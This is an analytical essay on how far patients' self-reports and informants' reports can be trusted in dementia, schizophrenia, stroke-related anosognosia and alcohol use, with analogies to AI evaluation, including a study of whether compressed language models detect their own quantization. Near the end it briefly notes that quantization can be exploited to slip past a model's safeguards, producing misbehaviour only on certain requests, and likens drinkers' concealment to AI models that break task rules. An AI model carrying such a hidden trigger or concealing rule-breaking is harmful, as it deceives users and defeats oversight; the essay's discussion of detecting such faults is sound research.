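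A clinician who reads D as a measure of awareness has to assume that b is zero. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* (Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption and warns that an informant's anxiety, depression, burden or personality may distort the report. Even if b is zero, u covers denial and concealment as well as unawareness. Moore and colleagues note that some patients may keep quiet about their difficulties because of stigma.

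The same reasoning applies to an AI system. If an LLM judge rates a model's carelessness at 2.8 and the model rates itself at 1.4, the judge's rating may be too high or the model's may be too low. Researchers should at least publish both ratings, so that readers can compare each with a count of the model's actual mistakes.

### Burden, mood and contact

Caregiver burden is the physical, emotional and financial strain of looking after someone. In *The Influence of Caregiver Burden and Mood Symptoms on Informant‐Reported Functional Abilities*, Simone, McKniff and colleagues (2025) asked informants how well 183 older adults managed everyday tasks. The older adults lived in the community, and most were cognitively healthy. The informants' ratings of impairment correlated at 0.61 with their own burden, but only at −0.35 with the older person's test scores. Adding the informants' burden and mood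 to the analysis raised the explained variation in the ratings from 13% to 37%.

A correlation between relatives' burden and their ratings of the patient cannot show whether exhausted relatives exaggerate or whether the patient's real difficulties cause both. Someone who can no longer manage the bills or the cooking creates work for the family, and a short set of cognitive tests may miss some of what the relative deals with. The patient's unawareness of these difficulties can add to the strain, for instance when the patient insists on driving. The editorial *To Know or Not to Know* describes a study of couples living with dementia in which poorer agreement between the partners' accounts was associated with less independence in the patient and more stress in the carer.

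Research on apathy has the same problem. *Assessment of apathy in neurological patients using the Apathy Motivation Index* found that the gap between patients' and caregivers' ratings was moderately related to the caregiver's burden and weakly related to the patient's cognitive ability, which suggests that bias plays a part. Zhao, Scholcz and colleagues (2025), in *Self- versus caregiver-reported apathy across neurological disorders*, found more support for impaired awareness in 335 patients with ten conditions. Caregivers' ratings put 44% of the patients above the threshold for apathy, while the patients' own ratings put 21% above it. The gap was wider in patients with worse cognition and widest in those with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, an illness known for poor insight.

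Zhao's team also tested 19 healthy people, who rated themselves as slightly more apathetic than their partners rated them. So relatives do not seem to exaggerate by default, though the partners of healthy people are not carers and have little reason for resentment.

Depression and anxiety in the informant appear to matter less than burden. In Simone's study, each had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings, and neither made a significant difference once the analysis included burden. However, Chingono and colleagues cite an older study in which wives with more symptoms of anxiety or depression tended to rate their husbands as more impaired on the IQCODE.

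How much contact an informant needs is less clear. ADNI asked for frequent contact, for example ten hours a week. Less may be enough, because the 2021 review by Cacciamani and colleagues describes a study in which informants' ratings predicted decline better than chance even if they lived elsewhere and spoke to the patient less than daily. Better than chance is a low bar, though. In the Spanish study, 85% of the informants who agreed that there was a problem were spouses or children, compared with 72% of those who reported little or none. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues may therefore have classed some people as complaining too much when their informants had simply seen too little. (Whether a spouse, a child or a friend makes the best informant is a further question, and the answer may depend on the symptom.)

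### How clinicians respond

One response is to measure the strain on the informant. In the Healthy Aging Brain Care Monitor, the patient and caregiver answer the same 27 questions, and the caregiver answers four more about their own quality of life. In *Detecting Anosognosia from the Prodromal Stage of Alzheimer's Disease*, the difference between the two sets of answers about cognition separated 12 patients with very early Alzheimer's disease from 30 healthy people with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the answers about the caregiver's quality of life raised the score to 0.94.

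The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The healthy people's partners had almost no burden to report, so the burden questions would have helped separate the groups whether or not they measured unawareness. The combined scale also counts a relative's burden as a further sign that the patient is unaware, but a clinician worried that strained relatives exaggerate would want to give their ratings less weight.

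A better check is to ask patients to estimate their own score on a test. Hannesdottir and Morris, whose method the 2021 review describes, subtract the actual score from the estimated score, divide by the maximum and multiply by 100. A patient who thinks she remembered 15 words out of 20, but remembered six, gets 45. A relative's mood can't affect this figure, but the task is unfamiliar, and healthy people may also find it hard to judge how well they did.

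Such estimates may not measure the same thing as D. In the study of the Healthy Aging Brain Care Monitor, patients with larger discrepancies also misjudged how many errors they made on a computer task. But Bastin and colleagues (2021), one of the teams in the review of mild impairment, found no correlation between D and patients' ability to predict which items they would recognise. A patient may know that he has just done badly on a test and still describe his memory as good, because the failure does not change his lasting view of himself. The 2021 review cites several studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease did this.

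Moore and colleagues recommend combining the patient's account, the informant's account and objective tests. An earlier review, cited in the study of the Healthy Aging Brain Care Monitor, compared 49 ways of assessing anosognosia in dementia and recommended a shortened AQ-D and the Clinical Insight Rating scale for routine use. For the second, the clinician interviews both patient and caregiver and then judges the patient's awareness. The clinician can ask the daughter for an example and then ask the father about it, but the result depends on the clinician's judgement.

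Many patients have no informant. Only 62% of the people in Chang's study could name one, and white participants were over-represented among those who could. Socially isolated people may be at higher risk of dementia, so a clinic that relies on relatives could miss some of the patients who most need attention. For patients without an informant, Moore and colleagues suggest adding a brief self-estimate to an ordinary cognitive test and comparing it with the result.

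## Schizophrenia: which source to trust for which symptom

The dementia studies mostly favoured the relative's rating over the patient's. In schizophrenia the better source depends more on the symptom, because the illness includes both experiences only the patient has, such as hearing voices, and behaviour that others may notice first. The standard rating scale therefore specifies where the evidence for each symptom should come from.

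### How the PANSS assigns sources

The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) has 30 items, which a clinician rates from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). Seven items cover positive symptoms, which the illness adds to a person's experience, such as delusions. Another seven cover negative symptoms, which are losses, such as a lack of interest in other people. The remaining 16 cover other symptoms, such as anxiety and poor attention. Total scores can range from 30 to 210, but most stable outpatients score between 60 and 80, according to *Reducing guesswork in schizophrenia treatment* (Opler, Opler and Malaspina, 2006).

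In the drug company Lundbeck's copy of the *Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS)*, every item has a "basis for rating", which lists the information the rater should use. The rater judges guilt mainly from what the patient says in the interview. For hallucinations, the rater also considers reports from family or care staff. For passive social withdrawal, the rater uses only those reports. A man who has avoided everyone all week may still talk readily to an interviewer.

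*Are informants required to obtain valid ratings* (Nielsen, Kølbæk and colleagues, 2023) reports that 14 of the 30 items need an informant for the best rating. Two of these, passive social withdrawal and active social avoidance, should depend on the informant alone. The other 16, including lack of insight, rely on the interview. The patient's own words are enough to rate lack of insight only because the rater already knows from other sources that the patient is ill.

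A patient with poor insight can be a reliable source on what he believes even when he is wrong about whether he is ill. If he tells the interviewer that the neighbours are pumping gas through the wall, he has given excellent evidence of a delusion, although he would call it a fact.

### Ratings with and without an informant

Nielsen's team studied outpatients with schizophrenia at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark. They found informants for 49 patients and rated 28 of those patients twice, at least two months apart, which gave 77 ratings. The informant was a partner, parent, friend or other personal contact in just over half of the ratings, and a case manager or social worker in the rest. Informants filled in a questionnaire about the past week, with yes-or-no questions and space for details.

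Four trained raters watched videos of the patient interviews. For each patient, the rater scored all 30 items from the interview alone, then the 14 informant items from the questionnaire alone, and finally all 30 items using both. The median total was 58 without the informant and 63 with one. The average difference was 4.3 points, or about 15% after subtracting the minimum score of 30. A patient whose sister fills in the questionnaire in March but not in June could therefore appear to improve by four points without changing.

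The average ratings for some of the items show who knew what:

| Item | Interview alone | Informant alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Hallucinations | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Suspiciousness | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Depression | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Poor impulse control | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Excitement | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Hostility | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Passive social withdrawal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

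The interview and informant ratings differ to a statistically significant degree for the first six items but not for the last two. For both delusions and hallucinations, the median rating was 4 (moderate) from the interview and 1 (absent) from the informant. In at least half of the ratings, then, the informant had reported no such symptom, perhaps because they had never heard about it.

Raters found more excitement, which covers agitation and sudden changes of mood, in informants' accounts than in interviews. A patient can sit calmly through an interview after pacing the flat all night. But the results did not divide neatly between private experience and visible behaviour. Poor impulse control is behaviour, yet raters found slightly more of it in the interviews.

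The study also compared a trained interviewer with a poorer instrument, a paper or online questionnaire that informants filled in. Nielsen and colleagues say that many informants find the questionnaire difficult. Its instructions recommend contacting informants to clarify their answers, but for practical reasons nobody did. The gap might have been smaller if someone had telephoned the partner and asked about the voices.

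### Why a second source raises the score

PANSS raters assign the highest score for which the evidence meets the criteria. On the 12 items that use both sources, an informant can therefore raise the score or leave it alone, but cannot lower it. If I is the score from the interview and F the score from the informant, the combined score is at least the larger of the two:

combined score ≥ max(I, F)

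Taking the higher of the two sources' scores raises the average even when neither source is biased. Suppose a symptom's true severity is 3, and each source independently gives a 2 or a 4 with equal probability, so each is right on average. The higher score is 4 in three cases out of four, so the combined score averages 3.5.

The study had no independent test of either score, so the rise from 58 to 63 does not prove that the higher score is more accurate. It would be more accurate if patients mostly left symptoms out and informants seldom invented them. That is plausible for hallucinations but less so for hostility, because the informant may be the person the patient is quarrelling with.

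On the two items reserved for informants, the informant's rating should have replaced the interviewer's, so the combined score could have fallen. The raters do not seem to have followed this rule consistently, because their combined average for passive social withdrawal was 2.9, while the informants' reports alone averaged 2.5. Nielsen's team suggest changing the rule so that both sources count. The figures give this some support, because both sources averaged 2.5 but the combined average was higher, so they must often have identified different patients as withdrawn.

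The 28 patients rated at two points in time improved by a median of 3 points when raters used informants and 1.5 points when they did not. Individual changes varied far more than that, and a six-item version of the scale showed no significant difference.

### Performance tests as the outside criterion

An American project called VALERO (Validation of Everyday Real-World Outcomes) had an outside criterion for everyday functioning, though not for symptoms. *Validating the Measurement of Real-World Functional Outcomes* reports its first phase, with 198 adults with schizophrenia in Atlanta and San Diego. The participants took cognitive tests and showed how they would handle everyday tasks, such as telephoning to reschedule a doctor's appointment or paying a utility bill. In a harder test, they had to pay several bills and leave a set sum in the account.

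Patients and informants separately described the patient's everyday functioning on six rating scales. The interviewer who had dealt with both then rated the patient on the same scales, with instructions to discount anything that seemed inaccurate. Interviewers' ratings on the best of the six, the Specific Levels of Functioning scale, explained 24% of the variation in tested ability. All six scales together explained 41%, according to Harvey (2011), who worked on the project. Harvey contrasts this with another study, in which patients' own reports explained about 5%.

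Part of that contrast is statistical. The VALERO analysis extracted what its three tests had in common, which removes some measurement error and makes a strong relationship easier to find. We shouldn't expect 100% either, because the tests measure what a patient can do in a quiet room, while everyday functioning also depends on mood, money and opportunity. For example, a woman who can write a cheque may leave the bills to her brother, and he would be right to say that she never pays them.

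### Relatives, friends and case managers

The interviewers had used both accounts, so their ratings could not show which had helped. Sabbag and colleagues (2011) examined the two accounts separately, using 193 of the patients. The informant was a friend or relative for 154 patients and a high-contact clinician (a case manager, psychiatrist, therapist or manager of a residential facility) for the other 39. The team compared each group's ratings on the six scales with scores on the cognitive tests and the test of everyday skills, for 12 correlations per group.

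Only one of the patients' 12 correlations was significant. Friends and relatives did little better, as their ratings tracked performance on only one scale. The clinicians' ratings tracked everyday skills on four of the six scales and cognitive performance on two, even though, as Harvey notes, they did not know the test scores. These counts understate the clinicians' result because it comes from a smaller group. A correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be significant in a group of 39, but only 0.16 in a group of 154.

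However, the clinicians and relatives rated different patients. Twenty-two of the 39 came from a single rehabilitation programme in Atlanta, where most patients lived in supervised accommodation. Staff there may have had unusually good opportunities to watch people cook, shop and handle money. The comparison shows that these clinicians were good informants, but not that a case manager would be a better informant than a mother who sees the same patient every day.

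Some evidence suggests that an informant's contact with the patient matters more than their profession. Harvey and Pinkham (2015), in *Impaired self-assessment in schizophrenia*, report that informants were more accurate the closer they came to a full caregiving role. They think someone who merely knows the patient and is willing to answer questions is likely to be uninformative. Harvey's earlier article suggests other reasons relatives and friends might be poor informants, including their own psychiatric or substance problems.

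The contrast with dementia may also depend on what informants can compare the patient with. A daughter who says her father has got worse at managing money is comparing him with how he was ten years ago. Many people with schizophrenia never fully acquired such skills, as Horan, Kalali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Enhancing Drug Development Methodology to Treat Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia*, so their relatives have no earlier level to compare with. A case manager can at least compare them with other patients.

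Interviewers may not be selective enough about whom they believe. Melnitsky, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Keep your participants close, but your informants closer*, compared ratings of cognitive problems from patients, informants and interviewers. The interviewers' ratings correlated at 0.92 with the informants', significantly more than with the patients'. Interviewers relied on informants this heavily even when the informant spent as little as two hours a week with the patient. Melnitsky's team have not yet compared the ratings with cognitive tests, so it is unclear whether this reliance is justified.

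### Errors in both directions

If every patient overstated their abilities by the same amount, their ratings would still correlate perfectly with their test scores. Correlations near zero mean the errors vary from patient to patient. *The Discrepancy between Subjective and Objective Evaluations of Cognitive and Functional Ability* summarises a study by Bowie and colleagues in which 36% of patients rated their functioning much as their informants did, 40% rated it higher and 24% rated it lower.

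Harvey and Pinkham describe one patient who overestimates his abilities and one who underestimates them. JR, aged 28, has never had a job. He says his cognitive abilities are average, though he scores at or below the first percentile, and he would like to be an accountant. LM, aged 48, once managed an auto parts store. He believes his skills have deteriorated too far for him to work and asks for an Alzheimer's assessment, but tests suggest that he is qualified for several jobs. Always accepting the more severe account would correct JR's mistake but not LM's.

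Experience may explain some of the difference. *Rationale and Challenges for a New Instrument for Remote Measurement* cites a study in which patients who had never been employed tended to rate their vocational abilities higher than patients with jobs did. In the same study, patients who always stayed at home alone rated their social abilities higher than people who often went out and met others did. These patients may be guessing about situations they have rarely been in, and a relative who has never seen them in those situations also has to guess.

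### When patient and caregiver agree

A much larger Italian study, *Accuracy of self-assessment of real-life functioning in schizophrenia* (Rocca, Brasso and colleagues, 2021), reached a more favourable conclusion about self-report. The researchers had 618 stable outpatients and their main caregivers complete the Specific Levels of Functioning scale, and classed only 17.6% of the patients as discordant with their caregivers.

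That percentage is less informative than it sounds. The team counted a patient as discordant if the gap between the two ratings fell outside the 95% limits of agreement, which researchers normally calculate from the spread of the gaps in the same sample. About 5% of patients will therefore fall outside the limits on each part of the scale, however large the typical disagreement is, and the team examined three parts. The average scores are better evidence. On the seven questions about relationships with other people, the average score was 23.2 from patients and 22.2 from caregivers. Agreement between individual patients and their caregivers was also high.

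The patients and caregivers did agree, but that doesn't show that either was accurate. Rocca and colleagues suggest that these caregivers, who shared much of the patients' lives, constantly made the patients aware of their limits. If so, the patients may have been repeating their caregivers' opinions, and the two accounts would not be independent. The team gave the patients performance tests but measured accuracy by agreement with the caregiver. The patients also had moderate impairment and good contact with mental health services, so they may have judged themselves more accurately than most people with schizophrenia would.

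*Insight in cognitive impairment assessed with the Cognitive Assessment Interview* found substantial to almost perfect agreement between patients' and informants' accounts of cognitive problems, but the same clinician interviewed both and assigned both ratings.

### Patients without an informant

In the Danish study, 24 of the original 73 patients had no informant who could contribute. Some patients know few people, some object to the clinician contacting anyone, and some clinics lack the time. Without an informant, raters have to score even the two informant-only items from the interview and other sources such as medical records. Those two items concern social withdrawal, and the most withdrawn patients are probably among the least likely to have an informant.

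Requiring an informant can seriously hinder recruitment for drug trials, and Horan and colleagues add that the difficulty varies between regions in international trials. But many published trials either did not use informants or do not report whether they did, which makes their PANSS scores hard to compare.

Even an available informant may see only a small part of the patient's life. Horan's team also warn that people named as informants may start paying closer attention and notice impairments they had missed. The patient would then seem to get worse during the trial even though their condition had not changed.

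### Actions and internal states in AI systems

A complete transcript can be a better source on an AI system's actions than any of these informants, because it doesn't depend on what a relative happened to see. For an internal state such as anxiety, however, the PANSS rater relies on what the patient says and on physical signs such as trembling. An observer of a model could likewise note that it described a task as frustrating and then abandoned it. But the rater believes the patient partly because people have similar bodies and because the rater knows what anxiety feels like. Neither reason applies to a language model, which has also learned from many human descriptions of frustration. A model's word therefore has the least support for the symptoms where clinicians depend most on the patient's word, and an outside observer who sees only behaviour cannot provide that support.

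## Paralysed patients and compressed models that do not notice their impairment

Paralysis is easier to check than anxiety or a hallucination, because anyone at the bedside can see whether an arm moves. Yet some stroke patients insist that a motionless arm has moved. Doctors call this condition, which Babinski described in 1914, anosognosia for hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body).

*The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes 29 such patients soon after a stroke in the right half of the brain. They claimed to have moved the paralysed limb in 31% of attempts to move one side of the body and 50% of attempts to move both. The condition cleared up within a week in 68% of them. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) gives estimates of its frequency after right-hemisphere damage ranging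 from 15% to 54%, depending on the method. Awareness also fluctuates, so a patient may describe the paralysis correctly and deny it moments later.

### Two questions about tying a knot

Clinicians usually ask why the patient is in hospital, then ask about the limbs. On a four-point scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis unprompted and 1 if they report it when asked about the strength of the limb. They score 2 if they acknowledge it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they never acknowledge it.

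Patients who acknowledge their paralysis may still not understand what it prevents them from doing. Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, describe an 89-year-old woman who rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten and her left leg at two. She used a wheelchair, but insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if the staff would let her.

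Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, asked 64 stroke patients about tasks that normally need both hands or both feet. The patient rated how well he could tie a knot in his present state, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as usual). The examiner then asked how well he himself could tie one if he were in the patient's present state. Both questions concern the same paralysis, so the answers should match.

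Some patients overestimated only their own abilities. Questions about tasks also revealed more unawareness than questions about the limb. Of the 42 patients with right-hemisphere damage, 29% were unaware that their arm was paralysed, while 52% overestimated their ability to do everyday activities. *A diagnostic test of unawareness of bilateral motor task abilities* (Nimmo-Smith, Marcel and Tegner, 2005) adds that this kind of overestimation outlasts denial of the paralysis itself.

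The evidence is mixed on whether patients become more aware of their paralysis when asked about it from another person's point of view. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (Besharati, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 without it, all after right-hemisphere strokes. The patients with anosognosia were more aware of their own paralysis when asked from another person's point of view. In a second experiment, the patients judged the abilities of someone playing a patient, and the point of view made no difference. An earlier study by Berti and colleagues used a similar procedure to ask patients from both points of view and found no difference.

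When the second question works, it can replace an informant, because the patient supplies the correct answer himself. His first answer could still be motivated denial, since he may find it easier to say that his doctor couldn't tie a knot than to admit that he can't. Marcel's team found signs of more than one cause, though patients might give a relative the same confident answer whatever the cause. Some patients did not notice a failed movement when it happened, while others noticed and quickly forgot. A third group gave bizarre explanations of how they would manage a two-handed task, which suggested that they had some idea of the problem.

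The examiner can be wrong too. Aimola Davies and her colleagues met a man with complete paralysis of his right side who said he could tie a handkerchief to a ring. This normally takes two hands, so his answer looked like a clear case of anosognosia, but he then tied the knot with his left hand. They recommend asking patients to demonstrate such tasks, or at least to describe how they would do them.

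### Comparing the patient with two caregivers

The Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATA-M) compares the patient's answers with a caregiver's. The patient looks at drawings of 12 tasks, such as washing dishes or climbing stairs, and rates each one from 0 (no problem) to 3 (great difficulty or impossible). Patients whose stroke has damaged their speech can point to the answer. The caregiver rates the same tasks, and the discrepancy score is the difference between the two totals, which can range from −36 to 36.

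To allow for errors by caregivers, Della Sala and colleagues (2009), in *Vata-m*, measured how much informants disagree with one another. For 36 patients they had ratings from both a relative or friend and a professional, such as a nurse or therapist. The two totals differed by 1.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The team set the threshold for unawareness two standard deviations above the average:

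1.9 + 2 × 2.2 = 6.3

A patient whose discrepancy score is 4 might therefore just have a somewhat pessimistic caregiver. Of the 63 patients in the analysis, 26 (41%) scored above the threshold.

This method allows for disagreement between informants, but not for exaggeration that they share. A comparison with measured strength gives some reassurance. A physiotherapist who had not acted as a caregiver tested the strength of 54 patients, and the caregivers' ratings of difficulty correlated with it at −0.47, so strength accounted for about 22% of the variation in the ratings.

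The test also includes four questions with obvious answers, such as whether the patient would have difficulty jumping over a lorry. Five patients failed at least one of them, and one caregiver failed two. Researchers who use an LLM judge could add similar questions to check whether its answers are based on the material.

The discrepancy score also cannot exceed the impairment the informant can see. If a caregiver rates a patient's difficulties at 10 out of 36, the score can be at most 10, even if the patient notices none of them.

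### Patients who watch themselves on video

A patient may dismiss a relative's opinion more easily than a recording. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues showed a patient with anosognosia a video of their own failed movements. The patient's awareness returned at once and lasted. According to Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi (2016), in *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer’s Disease*, Besharati and colleagues reported improvement in two more patients in 2015. These patients were first tested 15 and 89 days after their strokes. In 2024 Allum and colleagues used video feedback with another patient, and the effect was dramatic, but the unawareness came back.

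Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, judge that the gains from video last longer than those from treatments that stimulate the senses. One such treatment, stimulation of the balance organs through the ear, worked immediately, but its effect soon wore off. But the evidence on video comes from four patients, including the one who relapsed. The nine studies in the review together cover only 24 cases, and none was a randomised trial.

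Spontaneous recovery is another possible explanation, since anosognosia for hemiplegia often fades within weeks. This explanation is less convincing for a patient who recovered awareness immediately after watching a video, or who was still unaware after 89 days.

It is also unclear whether patients need to see themselves. Bertrand and colleagues describe a study of psychosis in which one group watched recordings of their own acute episodes and another watched an actor playing someone with acute psychosis. Both groups became more aware of their symptoms. Seeing the illness from outside may be enough, or both groups may have been recovering anyway.

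The video can help a paralysed patient only because the paralysis shows on the screen. The examiner asks the patient to move the left arm, and it stays on the blanket. If an impairment did not show on the video, neither the patient nor anyone else watching could notice it.

### An impairment made by rounding

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) borrowed this approach to test whether language models notice damage to themselves. They used quantization, a common way of compressing a model. Developers often store each of a model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, in 16 bits. Quantization uses fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware.

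Sixteen bits can represent up to 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Suppose the 16 permitted values for a group of weights run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. Weights of 0.4372 and 0.3891 then both become 0.4. Going from sixteen bits to four shrinks a model with 32 billion weights from about 64 gigabytes to a little over 16, but introduces billions of small rounding errors.

The team compressed four open models with between 8 and 32 billion weights to eight bits and to four bits per weight. Round-to-nearest (RTN) rounds each weight to the nearest available value, while the other two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to limit the damage. The researchers had an advantage over neurologists because they knew exactly what they had done to each model and had an undamaged copy for comparison.

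They asked the models whether anyone had modified them, whether their weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions so that the wording or the order of the options would not decide the result. In one condition the model received only the question. In the other, meant to resemble the video, the question came after a general question and the model's own answer to it.

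The models could not reliably report whether they had been compressed. Compression to eight bits made no meaningful difference to their answers. At four bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between compression methods. Izawa's team attribute the changes in the answers to damaged performance rather than awareness. Even the uncompressed models often described themselves wrongly, so a correct answer from a compressed one could easily be luck.

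The second condition is only loosely comparable to the video. A patient who sees his arm lying still knows what a working arm would have done. The model saw one of its own answers, with no example of what it would have written before compression. The researchers also did not ask a counterpart of Marcel's second question, about another model in the same state. (Other researchers have compared questions to models about themselves with general ones.)

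### What the text and the activations contain

A model might fail to report that it has been compressed because it lacks that information, or because it has the information but cannot use it. To find out which, Izawa and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart.

One set of probes used the models' answers to 3,000 questions. The researchers fed each answer into the uncompressed model and gave the probe the resulting activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes its input. Another set used the compressed models' own activations. Every version received identical questions, so differences in these activations had to come from the weights. The team also trained the uncompressed models to identify the source of a text, either from a single answer or by comparing answers.

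| Evidence | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, probe | just under 40% | 33% |
| Activations at the last word of the question, probe | nearly 100% in early and middle layers, above 80% later | 33% |
| One answer, trained model | 35% to 39% | 33% |
| Two answers side by side, trained model | 58% to 64% | 50% |
| Three answers side by side, trained model | 61% to 63% | 33% |

The activations therefore contained a great deal of information about compression that was almost entirely missing from the text. Each compressed version is a fixed set of weights, and the rounding shifts its activations in a consistent direction, so the probe could have reached its near-perfect score by recognising three particular networks, without detecting a general sign of damage.

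Comparing the three answers showed that compression left slight traces in the text. The trained models picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time but could not reliably tell 8-bit from 16-bit. If they recognised the 4-bit answer 85% of the time and guessed between the other two, they would average about 62%, which is almost exactly what they scored. Relatives of people with dementia also have a baseline for comparison when a questionnaire asks them to compare the patient with ten years ago. To make a similar comparison, an informant on a compressed model would need the uncompressed model's answer to the same question, which most users cannot get.

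Observing a model for longer might also help. The probe for Gemma-3-27B correctly identified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers, so hundreds of answers from the same model might together reveal compression that a single answer does not. Izawa's team tested their classifiers on one to three answers at a time.

The models also had little impairment to report. The probes used versions that the team had compressed with GPTQ, and even at four bits these lost only 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A relative might miss a similarly small loss in a person. By contrast, four-bit compression with RTN cut Qwen3-32B's score from 69.1% to 25.8%. Anyone who gave it the test would know that something was wrong, regardless of the model's self-report, and its ordinary answers might well have revealed the problem too. The result for text therefore applies to mild damage,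 and "anosognosia" is a rather strong word for failing to report that.

### Teaching a model to report its compression

Since the information was in the activations, the researchers tried to teach the models to report it. They trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model while its original weights stay fixed, and attached the same LoRA to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. All three received the same text, but the correct answer to the question about bits differed, so the LoRA could learn to answer correctly only by using differences inside the networks.

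Its accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even on wordings held out of training. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure for two of the models with three identical 16-bit copies under different labels. Accuracy stayed at chance, as it should when there is no difference to detect.

The skill disappeared when the team changed the compression method. They had trained the LoRA on GPTQ with weights in groups of 128, each with its own rounding scale. On models compressed to eight bits with AWQ or RTN, the answer was always "16-bit". Changing only the GPTQ group size, to 64 or 256, also sharply reduced accuracy. Training on GPTQ and AWQ together did not solve the problem.

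Izawa and colleagues explain that each method leaves its own pattern in the activations. On their account, the LoRA had learned which answer went with each pattern but nothing that the patterns had in common, so it could not recognise a new one. The models' other answers support this explanation. After training, the compressed models said more often that they were modified or quantized, but so did the uncompressed models.

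A LoRA trained on many more methods might do better. The researchers also suggest teaching a model what its activations look like when it is uncompressed, so that it can detect any change, or letting it reason before it answers. They switched reasoning off in these experiments and tested only models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies now offer.

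### When behaviour gives nothing away

A caregiver can contradict a paralysed patient because she sees the failure happen. Someone reading a single answer from a mildly compressed model has almost no evidence of the impairment, and being more honest or attentive, or asking a second reader, would not help. The first of the five conditions for a useful informant, that the informant has seen the behaviour, should therefore also require that the fault affects the behaviour the informant sees.

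Tools that read activations, which auditors also use to look for hidden behaviour, can find some faults of this kind. They are more like a brain scan than a relative's report, and the probes here could identify compression only because the researchers had labelled examples of it. Whoever compressed the model knows how many bits they used, so a record of that decision would be a much simpler way to settle whether a model has been quantized. People who use a model over the internet usually cannot see such records.

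Most users can ignore a fault that barely affects a model's answers, unless it comes from deliberate tampering. Izawa's team cite research showing that an attacker can exploit quantization to get around a model's safeguards. A model altered this way might misbehave only on certain requests, so even an informant who had used it every day for months might never have seen anything wrong.

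## Drinking, cheating and confession: reports that could cost the speaker

People who drink heavily usually know that they drink, even if they don't regard it as an illness. When a drinker gives a false answer, concealment is therefore a likelier explanation than it is for a paralysed patient who insists that his arm has moved. An honest answer may cost the drinker a job, a marriage or a place on the waiting list for a new liver. (Memory matters too, since few people can say exactly how much they drank three Saturdays ago.)

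Alcohol researchers have long checked drinkers' answers against blood tests and reports from relatives and friends. The results show how much drinkers leave out, and give some idea of how far that depends on the consequences they could face for answering truthfully. Researchers now have similar evidence about AI models that break the rules of a task.

### Agreement at the start of treatment

Project MATCH was a large American trial that tested whether some patients with alcoholism do better in one kind of treatment than another. *Talk is cheap* (Babor, 2000) compared self-reports, collateral reports and blood tests for the trial's 1,726 patients, at admission and a year after treatment ended. At admission, patients and collaterals agreed 97.1% of the time. The blood test, which measured a liver enzyme that heavy drinking often raises (GGTP), was much less useful, as it was positive in only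 39.7% of the patients who admitted to drinking heavily.

The setting explains much of the 97.1% agreement. Nearly everyone who enters treatment for alcoholism has been drinking heavily, and there is little point in denying it. If 98% of patients and 98% of collaterals said yes, they would agree about 96% of the time even if their answers were unrelated.

By the follow-up, some patients had a relapse to admit, and agreement with collaterals had fallen to 84.7%. Agreement with the blood test rose to 51.6%, but where the two differed, the patient's own account was still the more sensitive measure of how much he had drunk. Patients whose sources disagreed tended to have more severe drinking problems and more cognitive impairment. Babor thinks this could have impaired their recall, so concealment may explain only part of the disagreement.

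Babor concludes that in trials with volunteers, blood tests and collateral informants add too little to justify their routine use, and that researchers should spend the money on better interviews. For blood tests, this conclusion depends on the quality of the test, because one that misses six in ten people who admit to heavy drinking has little chance of exposing someone who denies drinking.

### What collaterals missed

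The patients in Project MATCH had already sought help, but Chermack, Singer and Beresford (1998), in *Screening for Alcoholism Among Medical Inpatients*, studied 581 people who were in hospital for other reasons. They asked each patient the four CAGE questions: whether they had ever felt they should cut down, been annoyed by criticism of their drinking, felt guilty about it, or taken a drink first thing in the morning. Two or more "yes" answers suggest a drinking problem. They then telephoned a collateral, a spouse or partner in about half of cases, and asked the same questions about the patient.

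| Whose answers suggested a problem | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 66 |
| Patient only | 98 |
| Collateral only | 29 |
| Neither | 388 |

Of the 193 patients whom at least one source flagged, the collaterals failed to flag 98, and 29 did not flag themselves. A wife may not know that her husband feels guilty, which explains some of the gap. But patients also reported an average of 2.85 consequences of their drinking, such as withdrawal symptoms or trouble at work, while collaterals reported an average of 1.55.

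The 29 patients whom only the collateral flagged had mostly disclosed how much they drank. They reported an average of 9.4 drinks a week, more than any of the other three groups, and their collaterals gave a similar figure of 10.8. The patients and their collaterals disagreed about whether the drinking had caused the guilt, annoyance or worry that the CAGE questions cover.

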